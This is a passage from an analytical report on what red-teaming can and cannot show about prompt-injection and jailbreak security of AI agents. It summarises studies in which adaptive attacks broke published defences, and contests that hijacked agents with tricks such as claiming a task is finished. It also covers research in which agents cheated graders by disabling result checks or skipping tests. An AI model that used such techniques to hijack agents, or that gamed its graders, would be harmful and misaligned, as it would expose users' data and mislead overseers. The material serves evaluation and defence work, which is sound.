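| Finding on attacks | Success in fewer than 1 task in 100 (testers succeeded in 0 of 400) |
| Finding on the sending tool | Nothing leaves the company until the employee approves it |
| Not covered | Attacks from a colleague's account, false summaries, harm when nobody is attacking |
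| Expires | 31 December 2026 |
| Ends earlier if | The developer changes the model, tools, instructions or filters, or anyone obtains a file within the budget |

The budget includes practice because real attackers can rehearse. A harmful draft counts as a successful attack even before the employee sees it, so the finding on attacks doesn't depend on how carefully she reads drafts. The 400 tasks could take up to 80,000 emails, and programs would have to write most of them. Completing all 400 tasks without a successful attack can support the stated rate, provided the tasks are a fair sample of what employees ask for.

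### The argument behind the certificate

The 400 tasks alone don't justify the certificate. The tester needs a longer argument, and much of its evidence comes from elsewhere.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the version that the testers attacked | Release records, and the model supplier's promise not to replace the model without notice | No |
| Real attackers have no more access or resources than the certificate assumes | Incident reports, logs of attempted attacks, an estimate of what the files are worth | No |
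| The 400 tasks resemble what employees ask for | Usage records | No |
| Attackers within the budget failed on all 400 tasks | Adaptive attacks by people and programs | Yes |
| The testers were as skilled as the attackers the certificate covers | Their results on other agents, and whether they find weaknesses that someone has planted as a check | Partly |
| The sending tool always waits for approval | Code review, and a script that tries every way around the tool's limits | Partly |
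| Someone will notice if the assistant becomes less secure, and will withdraw the certificate | Monitoring, rewards for reported attacks, a named person with the authority to withdraw it | No |

Ten more rounds would give a developer better evidence about the success rate, but not about whether thieves will stop at 200 emails. If a thief can send 20,000, the finding may be accurate but give the buyer very little information about that thief.

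Outside assessors are starting to use a similar mix of evidence at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four of them to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine. The claims concern whether models covertly work against their developers, a different risk from hijacking. Apollo will check whether training encouraged this, whether strong evaluations and red-teaming can elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Three of the four claims need evidence beyond attacks, such as training data and records of how staff use the models.

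It is probably hardest to show that somebody will withdraw the certificate when they should, because that depends on how people behave under commercial pressure. The AI Security Institute notes that a full safety case would include arguments about an organisation's safety culture. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blames the company's culture and thinks staff move on to the next launch too quickly to be careful enough. OpenAI responds that it continues to improve its practices. A buyer would have more reason to trust an expiry clause if an outside body could enforce it without the developer's consent.

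### Whether certificates become security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed red-teaming exercises in industry and the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, their targets, their resources and what people did with the results. They think red-teaming can be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theatre", a term popularised by the security expert Bruce Schneier for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

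Certificates could make this worse by rewarding easy tests. A developer who needs a pass has reason to choose a weak attacker, simple tasks and a lenient tester, and the tester wants to be hired again. Anderson's warning about evaluators paid by the vendor applies here.

People may also take a certificate to mean more than it does. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the security requirements behind it assumed a "non-hostile" community of users. The certificate was accurate, but a customer who planned to connect the system to the internet could easily have misunderstood it.

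Supporters of AIUC-1 reply that insurance gives testers a reason to be strict. The summary of a podcast with the company's co-founder, also titled *AIUC-1*, argues that a tester whose work supports an insurance policy has "skin in the game", and that nobody can fake a pass because the agent has to survive thousands of simulated attacks. The insurance argument is fairly strong if the insurer loses money when a certified agent fails. It works less well for rare or hidden thefts, since nobody can claim for a theft they haven't noticed. The number of attacks is much weaker evidence. If the attacks are static, an adaptive attacker could still break an agent that survives thousands of them, as Nasr and colleagues' results suggest.

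Outside testers also need to be free to publish unfavourable results. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals limit its conclusions. A certifier could ask for the same terms. It could also publish failed and withdrawn certifications, so that developers could not quietly try one tester after another until they passed.

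Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for people who plan and report red-teaming. A certificate like the specimen would contain many of the answers, which would address much of their complaint about vagueness, at least for buyers who read the whole document. Most people will see only a badge on the developer's website, so the certifier could require the badge to show the version, the type of attacker and the expiry date.

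## What one testing cycle can and cannot show

The specimen certificate states that attackers within the budget succeed on fewer than 1 task in 100, based on testers' failure on all 400 tasks they tried. This statistical inference holds only if real attackers behave much as the testers did.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose every attempt on the mail assistant has the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, 300 attempts have about a 5% chance of all failing, and if *p* is higher, that chance is even smaller. Therefore, 300 attempts without a success give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on *p*. As a shortcut, the bound is about 3/*n*.

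If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the attacker's chances if the true rate equals the bound.

| Clean attempts by testers | 95% upper bound per attempt | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts | Attacker's chance with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
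| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A test in which every attack fails puts an upper limit on a real attacker's chance of success. That limit depends on how many attempts the testers made for each one the attacker makes. If both make the same number, the test can't rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. To bring the limit below 5%, testers need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make. For an outsider who sends 200 emails, that means almost 12,000 test emails with no successes.

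The bound is the highest true rate that the test doesn't rule out, and the actual rate may be far lower or zero. But clean results also happen by luck. If a developer attacks 20 versions 300 times each, and every version has a true rate of 1%, it can expect about one of them to withstand all 300 attempts. A buyer who sees only that version's result will think it is better than the other 19.

The certificate's bound is based on the number of tasks, not emails. For 400 clean tasks, the bound is about 0.75%, which supports the claim of fewer than 1 in 100. Even if the testers sent 80,000 emails, they can't divide 3 by 80,000 to get a far lower bound per email, because emails aimed at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, testers send each of 30 emails 100 times, and each email either always works or never does. The 3,000 attempts then provide no more information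 than 30 would, so the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

*PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for tool-using agents, accounts for this problem when estimating uncertainty. It randomly samples whole episodes instead of single actions, and keeps attacks that share a task together as one group.

### Attackers who learn

The bound also holds only if an attacker's attempts resemble the testers'. If the testers sent 3,000 fake invoices, their result applies to fake invoices written by people like them, not to a kind of email they never thought of.

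Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained a language model to attack a defence called Data Sentinel. At first the defended system refused everything. Midway through training, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. Testers who stopped early would have reported almost no successful attacks.

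Nasr and colleagues released their work in October 2025 and published it at the academic conference USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
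|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters malicious text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, at least 90% against the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

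These are the headline results, and some combinations of defence and model did better. A static test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Against MetaSecAlign, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them and revises the promising ones. The gradient method uses the model's internal numbers to work out which words to change. The reinforcement learning method trains a language model to write better attacks. The search method keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the best ones, with up to 800 queries to the target. The human attackers were over 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they expected to work on each defence, so not every defence faced all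 four.

Human attackers and the search method had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people took part and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from having many different attackers. A public product will also have many different attackers, so this explanation offers its developer little reassurance.

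The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, are more mixed. Without any added defence, the fixed attacks never succeeded against it, so a developer who relied on them could have reported a clean result. The search succeeded in 75% of cases, typically after 58 queries. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and PIGuard, reduced the search's success to 47% and 49% respectively, although PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break these combinations too, but they didn't test that.

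They also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. Their results are therefore strong evidence against claims of near-zero success rates, but weaker evidence against the view that red-teaming makes attacks too expensive. Still, the query counts don't lend that view much support, since successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. They left out designs such as CaMeL because the fixed plans in those designs guarantee that the attack fails in most of the scenarios.

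Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with a success rate above 50% against each.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an experiment can do for a defence is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". How strongly that result supports the defence depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. Three thousand failed attacks by people who understand the defence and keep revising their approach are much better evidence than three thousand failed replays from a list, even though the formula gives the same bound for both.

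### What two public competitions found

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to attack agents built on 22 models across 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a medical clerk's assistant had to keep each patient's records from other patients. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes. Entrants eventually broke every model on every kind of behaviour they targeted.

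Attackers could target an agent directly, by posing as its user, or indirectly, by planting text where the agent would read it. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%, a difference that matters for an assistant that regularly reads email from strangers.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition. With ten attempts per behaviour, the attacks succeeded for nearly every behaviour on most of the models. Since every attack had already worked at least once, this experiment measures how well existing attacks transfer to other models, not how often a new attack works.

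In an indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 entrants attacked 13 models and broke every one at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so entrants showed no sign of running out of attacks. For several models, the growth became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that entrants had found effective methods by then and were reusing them. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Testers who stopped after 3,000 attempts might have missed methods like this and underestimated how many attacks would succeed in the next few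 thousand.

Entrants' learning also affects comparisons between models in the same contest. The organisers of the 2025 competition added OpenAI's o3 late, after entrants had practised on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

### What a rate of 0.5% means over 100 attempts

If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% rate, at least one success would be practically certain.

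But the chance of success varied between tasks, as it did in Anthropic's own tests. If it had been 0.5% for every task, entrants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. The 39% figure is therefore too high for many tasks and too low for a few weak ones. It also averages over beginners and experts. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results, and an attacker as skilled as they were would do better than the average.

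Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to project from a few attempts to many. They studied jailbreaks rather than hijacked agents, but the mathematics is the same. They assume that the success rate varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from up to 100 attempts on each request. The share of requests that remain unbroken after *N* attempts then falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−*α*), where a small *α* means many requests are very hard to break.

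For example, suppose *α* is 0.4 and half the requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. About 20% of all requests should then remain unbroken after 1,000. If every request had the same chance of being broken on each attempt, only 0.1% would. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000, their error averaged less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

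They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who tests each attack only once might therefore prioritize the wrong one for repair. If no attack succeeds, however, the estimation method adds nothing, because it can't estimate how the rates vary without any successes.

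Recording how long an attacker takes may be more useful for judging the resources an attack requires. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures whether agents assist with illegal tasks, points out that a plain success rate ignores the resources behind each success. It measures the time to the first success within a fixed number of strategies and turns, an approach borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. For the mail assistant, testers could report the share of tasks still unbroken after 10, 50 and 200 emails, and a buyer could look up the share for the number of emails a real thief might send.

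The 0.5% figure also depends on the contest's rules, which lowered it by requiring concealment. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in about 1% to 3% of cases, but when Opus did so, its reply also met the concealment criteria only 23.7% of the time. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed would probably have succeeded several times as often as the 0.5% figure suggests.

The organisers also raised the attack success rate by letting entrants read the conversation and asking companies to switch off any extra filters. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, although its effect is uncertain. Known attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

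### Testing the model instead of the agent

Many companies build agents on a model that someone else has already tested. They may be tempted to rely on those results, because testing a whole agent also requires reproducing its tools, its memory and the data it normally reads.

*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The comparison started with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded plainly. An automated attacker then had four tries at rewording each request, and it succeeded with 15 of them (39%).

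Wicaksono and colleagues next built a sales-analysis system in which six agents, all running on the same model, passed work to one another. They recorded 29 points at which the system called the model and inserted the 15 successful attacks at each one. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% across these points, a variation that the test of the bare model had not revealed. The rate averaged 57% when the attack appeared as a message from a person and 40% when it appeared in the output of a tool.

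In a further experiment, Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 of the requests that had failed on the bare model and let the attacker adapt its wording to the agents' work in progress. Some of these requests then succeeded. The researchers call these "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that exist in the agent but not in the model alone.

That name may be too strong. The attacker had five tries at each of 29 points in the agent system, but only four tries in total on the bare model, where some of the requests might also have succeeded with more attempts. The study also covers only one small model, set to its lowest level of reasoning, in one application. The harmful requests came from a general collection rather than from attacks on a shop's data. The variation from point to point is more convincing, because the same 15 attacks produced it.

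A whole agent can also be safer than its model. If the mail assistant's sending tool rejects outside addresses, the assistant can't send a file to a stranger even when an email deceives the model. A model's test result, good or bad, therefore can't be assumed to hold for every agent built on it. For the specimen certificate, testers have to attack the assistant as customers use it, with its real tools and filters switched on.

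### When the scoring is wrong

Testers usually let a program decide which attempts succeeded because there are thousands to judge, but the program's count can be badly wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, reports that an automated tool counted a large number of successful jailbreaks. When people read the replies, they found that most were refusals, which the tool had counted because they quoted the harmful phrase it was searching for.

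According to the paper, simple scoring programs of this kind recognise about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of failures as successes. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and 100 of them really succeed. The program would count 90 of those as successes, along with 2,970 of the 9,900 failures. The testers would report a success rate of 31% when the true rate is 1%, and only about 3% of the reported successes would be real. For even half of them to be real, the program would have to count fewer than 1 in 100 failures as successes.

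The problem is worse when successful attacks are rare, so it grows as agents become more secure. A developer could cut the real attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% and hardly change the reported rate.

A clean result contains no false alarms, but it may include successes that the program missed. If the program detects only half of real successes, 300 clean attempts give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. The formula can't correct for a program that misses a whole type of success. For example, a program that checks only the mail assistant's attachments would miss a file that the assistant pasted into the body of a message.

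Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called StruQ, their trained attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score was not useful evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

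Red-teaming works better when testers can check what an agent did instead of interpreting what it wrote. Dziemian and colleagues could check the harmful action in most scenarios, but they relied on a language model to grade concealment. A reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion to pass. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data, so a different threshold would have produced somewhat different success rates.

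Both the 2025 competition and the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues let people appeal to human judges when an automated decision seemed wrong. Appeals mainly help correct missed successes, because entrants who want a prize have no reason to challenge a decision that wrongly counts their attempt as a success.

### What changes after the test

An attack that fails during a round may succeed later even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers learn more about the system. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Their search for attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge. The results of a test in which attackers don't know the design can therefore go out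 of date as soon as somebody publishes or leaks the design. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence from the start.

Attackers may also learn by attacking other products. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in their contest. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken weak models seldom worked on strong ones, and none that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Developers of average agents therefore have reason to worry about attacks developed against much stronger agents.

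Old attacks may still work after the developer switches to a newer model. Dziemian and colleagues also ran the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a substantial improvement against known attacks, but it doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have done against 464 people trying to break it.

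### Comparing one version with another

Developers often run a round of red-teaming to test whether a new version is harder to attack than the last one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many such conclusions rest on comparing attack success rates that measure different things.

Agents may well have become more secure between the two competitions, but the success rates for indirect attacks can't show by how much. These attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions in the 2025 competition and in 3.2% of attempts in the contest published a year later, so the two rates measure different things. The second contest also usually required concealment, and it used different scenarios and models.

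Even within one contest, the people attacking two versions of a system may differ. Nasr and colleagues set up pairs of challenges with the same task, one with a defence and one without. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have helped attackers. More likely, the people who attacked the filtered version were more skilled or had already practised on a similar challenge.

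A fair comparison tests both versions on the same tasks, with the same scoring and with attackers of similar skill who have the same budget. The attackers should be free to adapt to each version. If they only replay attacks they developed against the old version, the new one has an unfair advantage.

Small differences also take many attempts to detect. Suppose hardening reduces the true attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers would need about 4,700 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With only a few hundred on each, the hardened version could easily have the higher measured rate.

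### Claims that one round can support

A careful round can support four kinds of claim about the version that the testers attacked:

- A specific weakness exists. One confirmed success is enough, even if the attack usually fails.
- A fix stops a specific attack. Testers have to replay the attack several times, because many successful attacks in the contest failed on a second run against the same model. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, ten failures in a row afterwards would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 times.
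- One version resists attack better than another under the same protocol.
- Attackers like the testers succeed less often than a stated rate, within a stated budget.

The same round can't support these claims:

- No successful attack exists. Even a perfectly clean result leaves this open, for the logical reasons that sceptics of testing give.
- A more skilled attacker, or one with many more attempts, would also fail.
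- A fix that stops one attack also stops related ones. Testers can find this out only with new attacks on the repaired version.
- Every product built on the model is as secure as the one tested.
- The result will still hold after the developer changes the agent or attackers learn something new.

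## Whether fixing known attacks stops new ones

Suppose a tester obtains the employee's tax documents with an email telling the mail assistant that her summary is finished and that it should now forward them. The developer retrains the model on this email, and the attack stops working. The model may have learned not to rely on emails to judge whether a task is finished, in which case thousands of attack emails that nobody has written yet will fail too. Or it may have learned only to reject this wording, in which case the tester can still get the documents with a paraphrase.

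If fixes usually remove a whole class of attack, a developer who finds a few classes per round will eventually have few left to find. But the assistant may be about as easy to attack after the tenth round as after the first if fixes usually remove only the wording that testers caught, much like the agent with a million rare weaknesses.

Only attacks that weren't used to develop a fix can show whether it stops new attacks or just the known ones. Testers can start with paraphrases of the known attacks, but a new search by an attacker who can see how the repaired system responds is a much harder test.

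### What Microsoft and Google reported

In 2024 Microsoft described using a break-fix cycle to make Phi-3, a family of small language models, less likely to produce harmful replies. A red team attacked a version, staff prepared training examples for the weaknesses it found, and Microsoft retrained the model and sent it back to the red team. The cycle addressed harmful text from a chatbot, not hijacked tools. Microsoft also ran it to build a product rather than to test the method, so it gives little evidence on whether repeating the cycle worked better than training once on all the same examples would have.

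*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks closer to the mail assistant example, in which a malicious email gets Google's model Gemini to forward a user's private mail. Google continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attack programs use invented conversations and secrets to find a text that works on many of them, and Google then scores that text on private data that wasn't used to find it. A text that still works is especially worrying because an attacker could send it to many users.

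Google used what it learned from Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5 on attacks. Shi and colleagues report that this training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. But they claim better resistance only to known attacks. Nobody can list every possible attack, so they don't consider the model truly robust. They want further defences in the software and hardware around it.

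Like Nasr and colleagues, they found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed set of attacks. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later showed limited robustness.

### Four rounds against the same attacker

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures progress from round to round by setting an automated attacker against a guardrail, a filter that decides which requests may reach a chatbot. The attacker took harmful requests from a public collection and had up to 30 attempts to disguise each one. Another model then studied the successful attacks, wrote general rules against them and tested the rules on harmless requests. The next round began with a new search for attacks on the updated guardrail.

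The guardrail stopped none of the harmful requests at first, but 45% by the fourth round. Successful attacks took 11.09 attempts on average, up from 1.50. The attacker started its search over each time, so the guardrail must have been detecting more than the exact wording of old attacks. Later versions also did better against attacks saved from earlier rounds, so new rules hadn't displaced the old ones.

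For the remaining 55% of requests, the attacker still found a disguise that worked within 30 attempts. This rate per request is much higher than the rate per attempt, and it would probably rise if the attacker could make more than 30 attempts. A company could not rely on the guardrail to keep a determined user from getting an answer.

The result looks better when judged by the attacker's cost. The average of 11.09 leaves out the requests on which the attacker gave up. If it used all 30 attempts on each of those, it made about 36 attempts per success, 24 times as many as at the start. But the attack was still cheap. Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole fourth round, attack and defence together, would cost $4.31 at ordinary prices for the models.

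The study also shows that a static test set can be a poor measure of this kind of progress. The initial guardrail stopped 96% of the prompts sampled from JailbreakBench, a fixed collection, and the final one stopped 99%. Those scores alone would suggest that the initial guardrail had almost no room for improvement, but it stopped nothing once the attacker could adapt.

Every round used the same attack program, so nobody knows how the final guardrail would do against a different adaptive attacker. The guardrail's task was also easier than the mail assistant's, because a guardrail can reject a suspicious request outright, while the assistant has to ignore a malicious instruction and still use the rest of the email.

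### A larger haul and a weaker defence

Developers often describe red-teaming by how many successful attacks it produced. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether a larger set of successful attacks makes better training material. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks and kept every successful injection. They then retrained a fresh copy of each model on each resulting set.

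Next, He and colleagues attacked the retrained models on 40 different tasks, using three kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. One was a fixed set of injections. The other two were programs that revised their injections over around 250 attempts per task. For each model, the researchers reported the worst of the three results.

In one comparison, the model retrained on more successful attacks did worse than the one retrained on fewer. Against the model Qwen3-4B, the attacker PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. Each set of injections was then used to retrain a model by reinforcement learning. In its worst result, attackers hijacked the model trained on PISmith's injections on 19 of 40 test tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

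These rates are high partly because He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B without defences. The results therefore show how well training protected known weak spots, and the rates over all tasks would probably be lower.

He and colleagues think that the attacks PISmith found included many versions of a few tricks. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, its training rewards it for using the trick on every task. PISmith and RL-Hammer also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the program satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model that trains on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few techniques.

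### Counting techniques instead of attacks

He and colleagues built an attack program, also part of PIPETTE, that earns extra reward for finding a new technique. To recognise one, it has to separate the technique from the wording:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. Software converts the descriptions into numbers that capture their meaning. It then looks for 32 recurring components that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions. One component is pretending that the user's task is finished. Another is presenting the malicious request as an item on the agent's own to-do list.
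3. When a new injection works, another language model judges how completely the known components explain it. The score runs from 0 to 1. A reworded old trick scores near 1, and a new technique scores near 0.

The program earns the extra reward only if the injection works and has a low score. It updates the components every 25 training steps and keeps the old records, so it can't collect the reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

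The same score gives some support to the explanation for PISmith's poor result. He and colleagues used it to measure how well each program's attacks explained a separate collection of attacks on Qwen3-4B. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. However, He and colleagues haven't checked the scores against human judgement.

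The next table shows on how many of the 40 test tasks the worst of the three attacks succeeded. Supervised training teaches the model to copy correct actions.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's haul | PISmith's haul | PIPETTE's haul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
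| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks. Even a gap as large as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two sets of attacks were equally useful for defence and the results were independent. The study is therefore good evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

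The evidence for variety is stronger, because PIPETTE's set of injections gave the best defence all four times. It was also the largest set for both models, so variety wasn't the only difference. But on Qwen3-4B it was only 16% larger than PISmith's, which hardly seems enough to cut hijacked tasks from 19 to 8.

The complete system also includes its own training method, which He et al. used to harden four models. They then tested three of these models against the two adaptive attackers. The attackers did best against GPT-OSS-20B, which they still hijacked on 4 of the 40 tasks (10%), down from 37 before hardening. A more capable attacker might have done better, because the attackers wrote their injections with a 4-billion-parameter model, far smaller than two of the three agents.

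Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers of agents ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered. That is a better question than how many attacks succeeded, though vendors may count techniques differently.

PIPETTE makes only one pass. He et al. did not search for new attacks against the hardened agents, and they acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after hardening.

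### One large repair or many small ones

Two studies that share several researchers have directly tested repeated rounds of attack and repair, but on automatic graders, the programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. An agent can cheat a grader, for example by deleting a test that its code would fail. Graders are a narrower target than an agent that reads open content, because a grader is mostly ordinary software with one fixed job, and instructions in an email can't change that job. Success at repairing graders therefore doesn't show that repairs to a language model will last.

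*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) gives language models three roles. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. A fixer changes the grader to block the attack, and a solver does the task honestly to check that the grader still accepts real work. The hacker then attacks the repaired grader.

The October study, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), compared this loop with a single repair. Software first moved the graders for 102 programming and computer tasks into separate sandboxes, and both methods started from these graders. For the single repair, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unchanged grader, and the fixer used them all at once. The loop ran for up to 15 iterations, with a new search for attacks after every accepted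 repair.

A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the hardening. The much stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the results while able to read the grader's code. The rates in the table are per attempt.

| Version of the grader | Attacks that succeeded | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Single repair, with checks on honest work | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 63.1% | 91.2% |
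| Single repair, without checks | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, without checks | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Repeating the process lowered the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points with checks and 15 without. In their discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare the full loop with the 72.5% for an unchecked single repair. This understates the loop's advantage, because its repairs had to pass the checks. But the loop could repair the grader many times and the other method only once, so some of the gain may come from the extra repairs rather than the new attacks.

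One task shows how new attacks can matter. The agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The hacker cheated by disabling the function that compared the agent's results with the right answers. When the fixer wrote a replacement, the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks faked the answers, skipped tests or ended the grading early, and each led to another repair. The version produced by the single repair left the original comparison function exposed. Opus 5 cheated successfully in all three attempts against that version and in none of three against the version produced by the loop.

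An attacker with an easy way in has little reason to look for a harder one. Attacks on the original grader are therefore likely to miss weaknesses that matter only after the first repair. Testers of the mail assistant could likewise miss other weaknesses if one kind of fake invoice kept working.

Most of the loop's improvement came in the first two iterations. Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two iterations, then to 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The rate was still falling, but an attacker who can read the grader's code could easily beat a grader that still fails on almost two thirds of attempts.

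### Where one repair covered many tasks

In the June study, Zhong and colleagues collected attacks that others had already reported, kept them out of the hardening, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out. After hardening, the attacks' success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where the tasks involve writing faster code for graphics processors, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a varied set of computer tasks.

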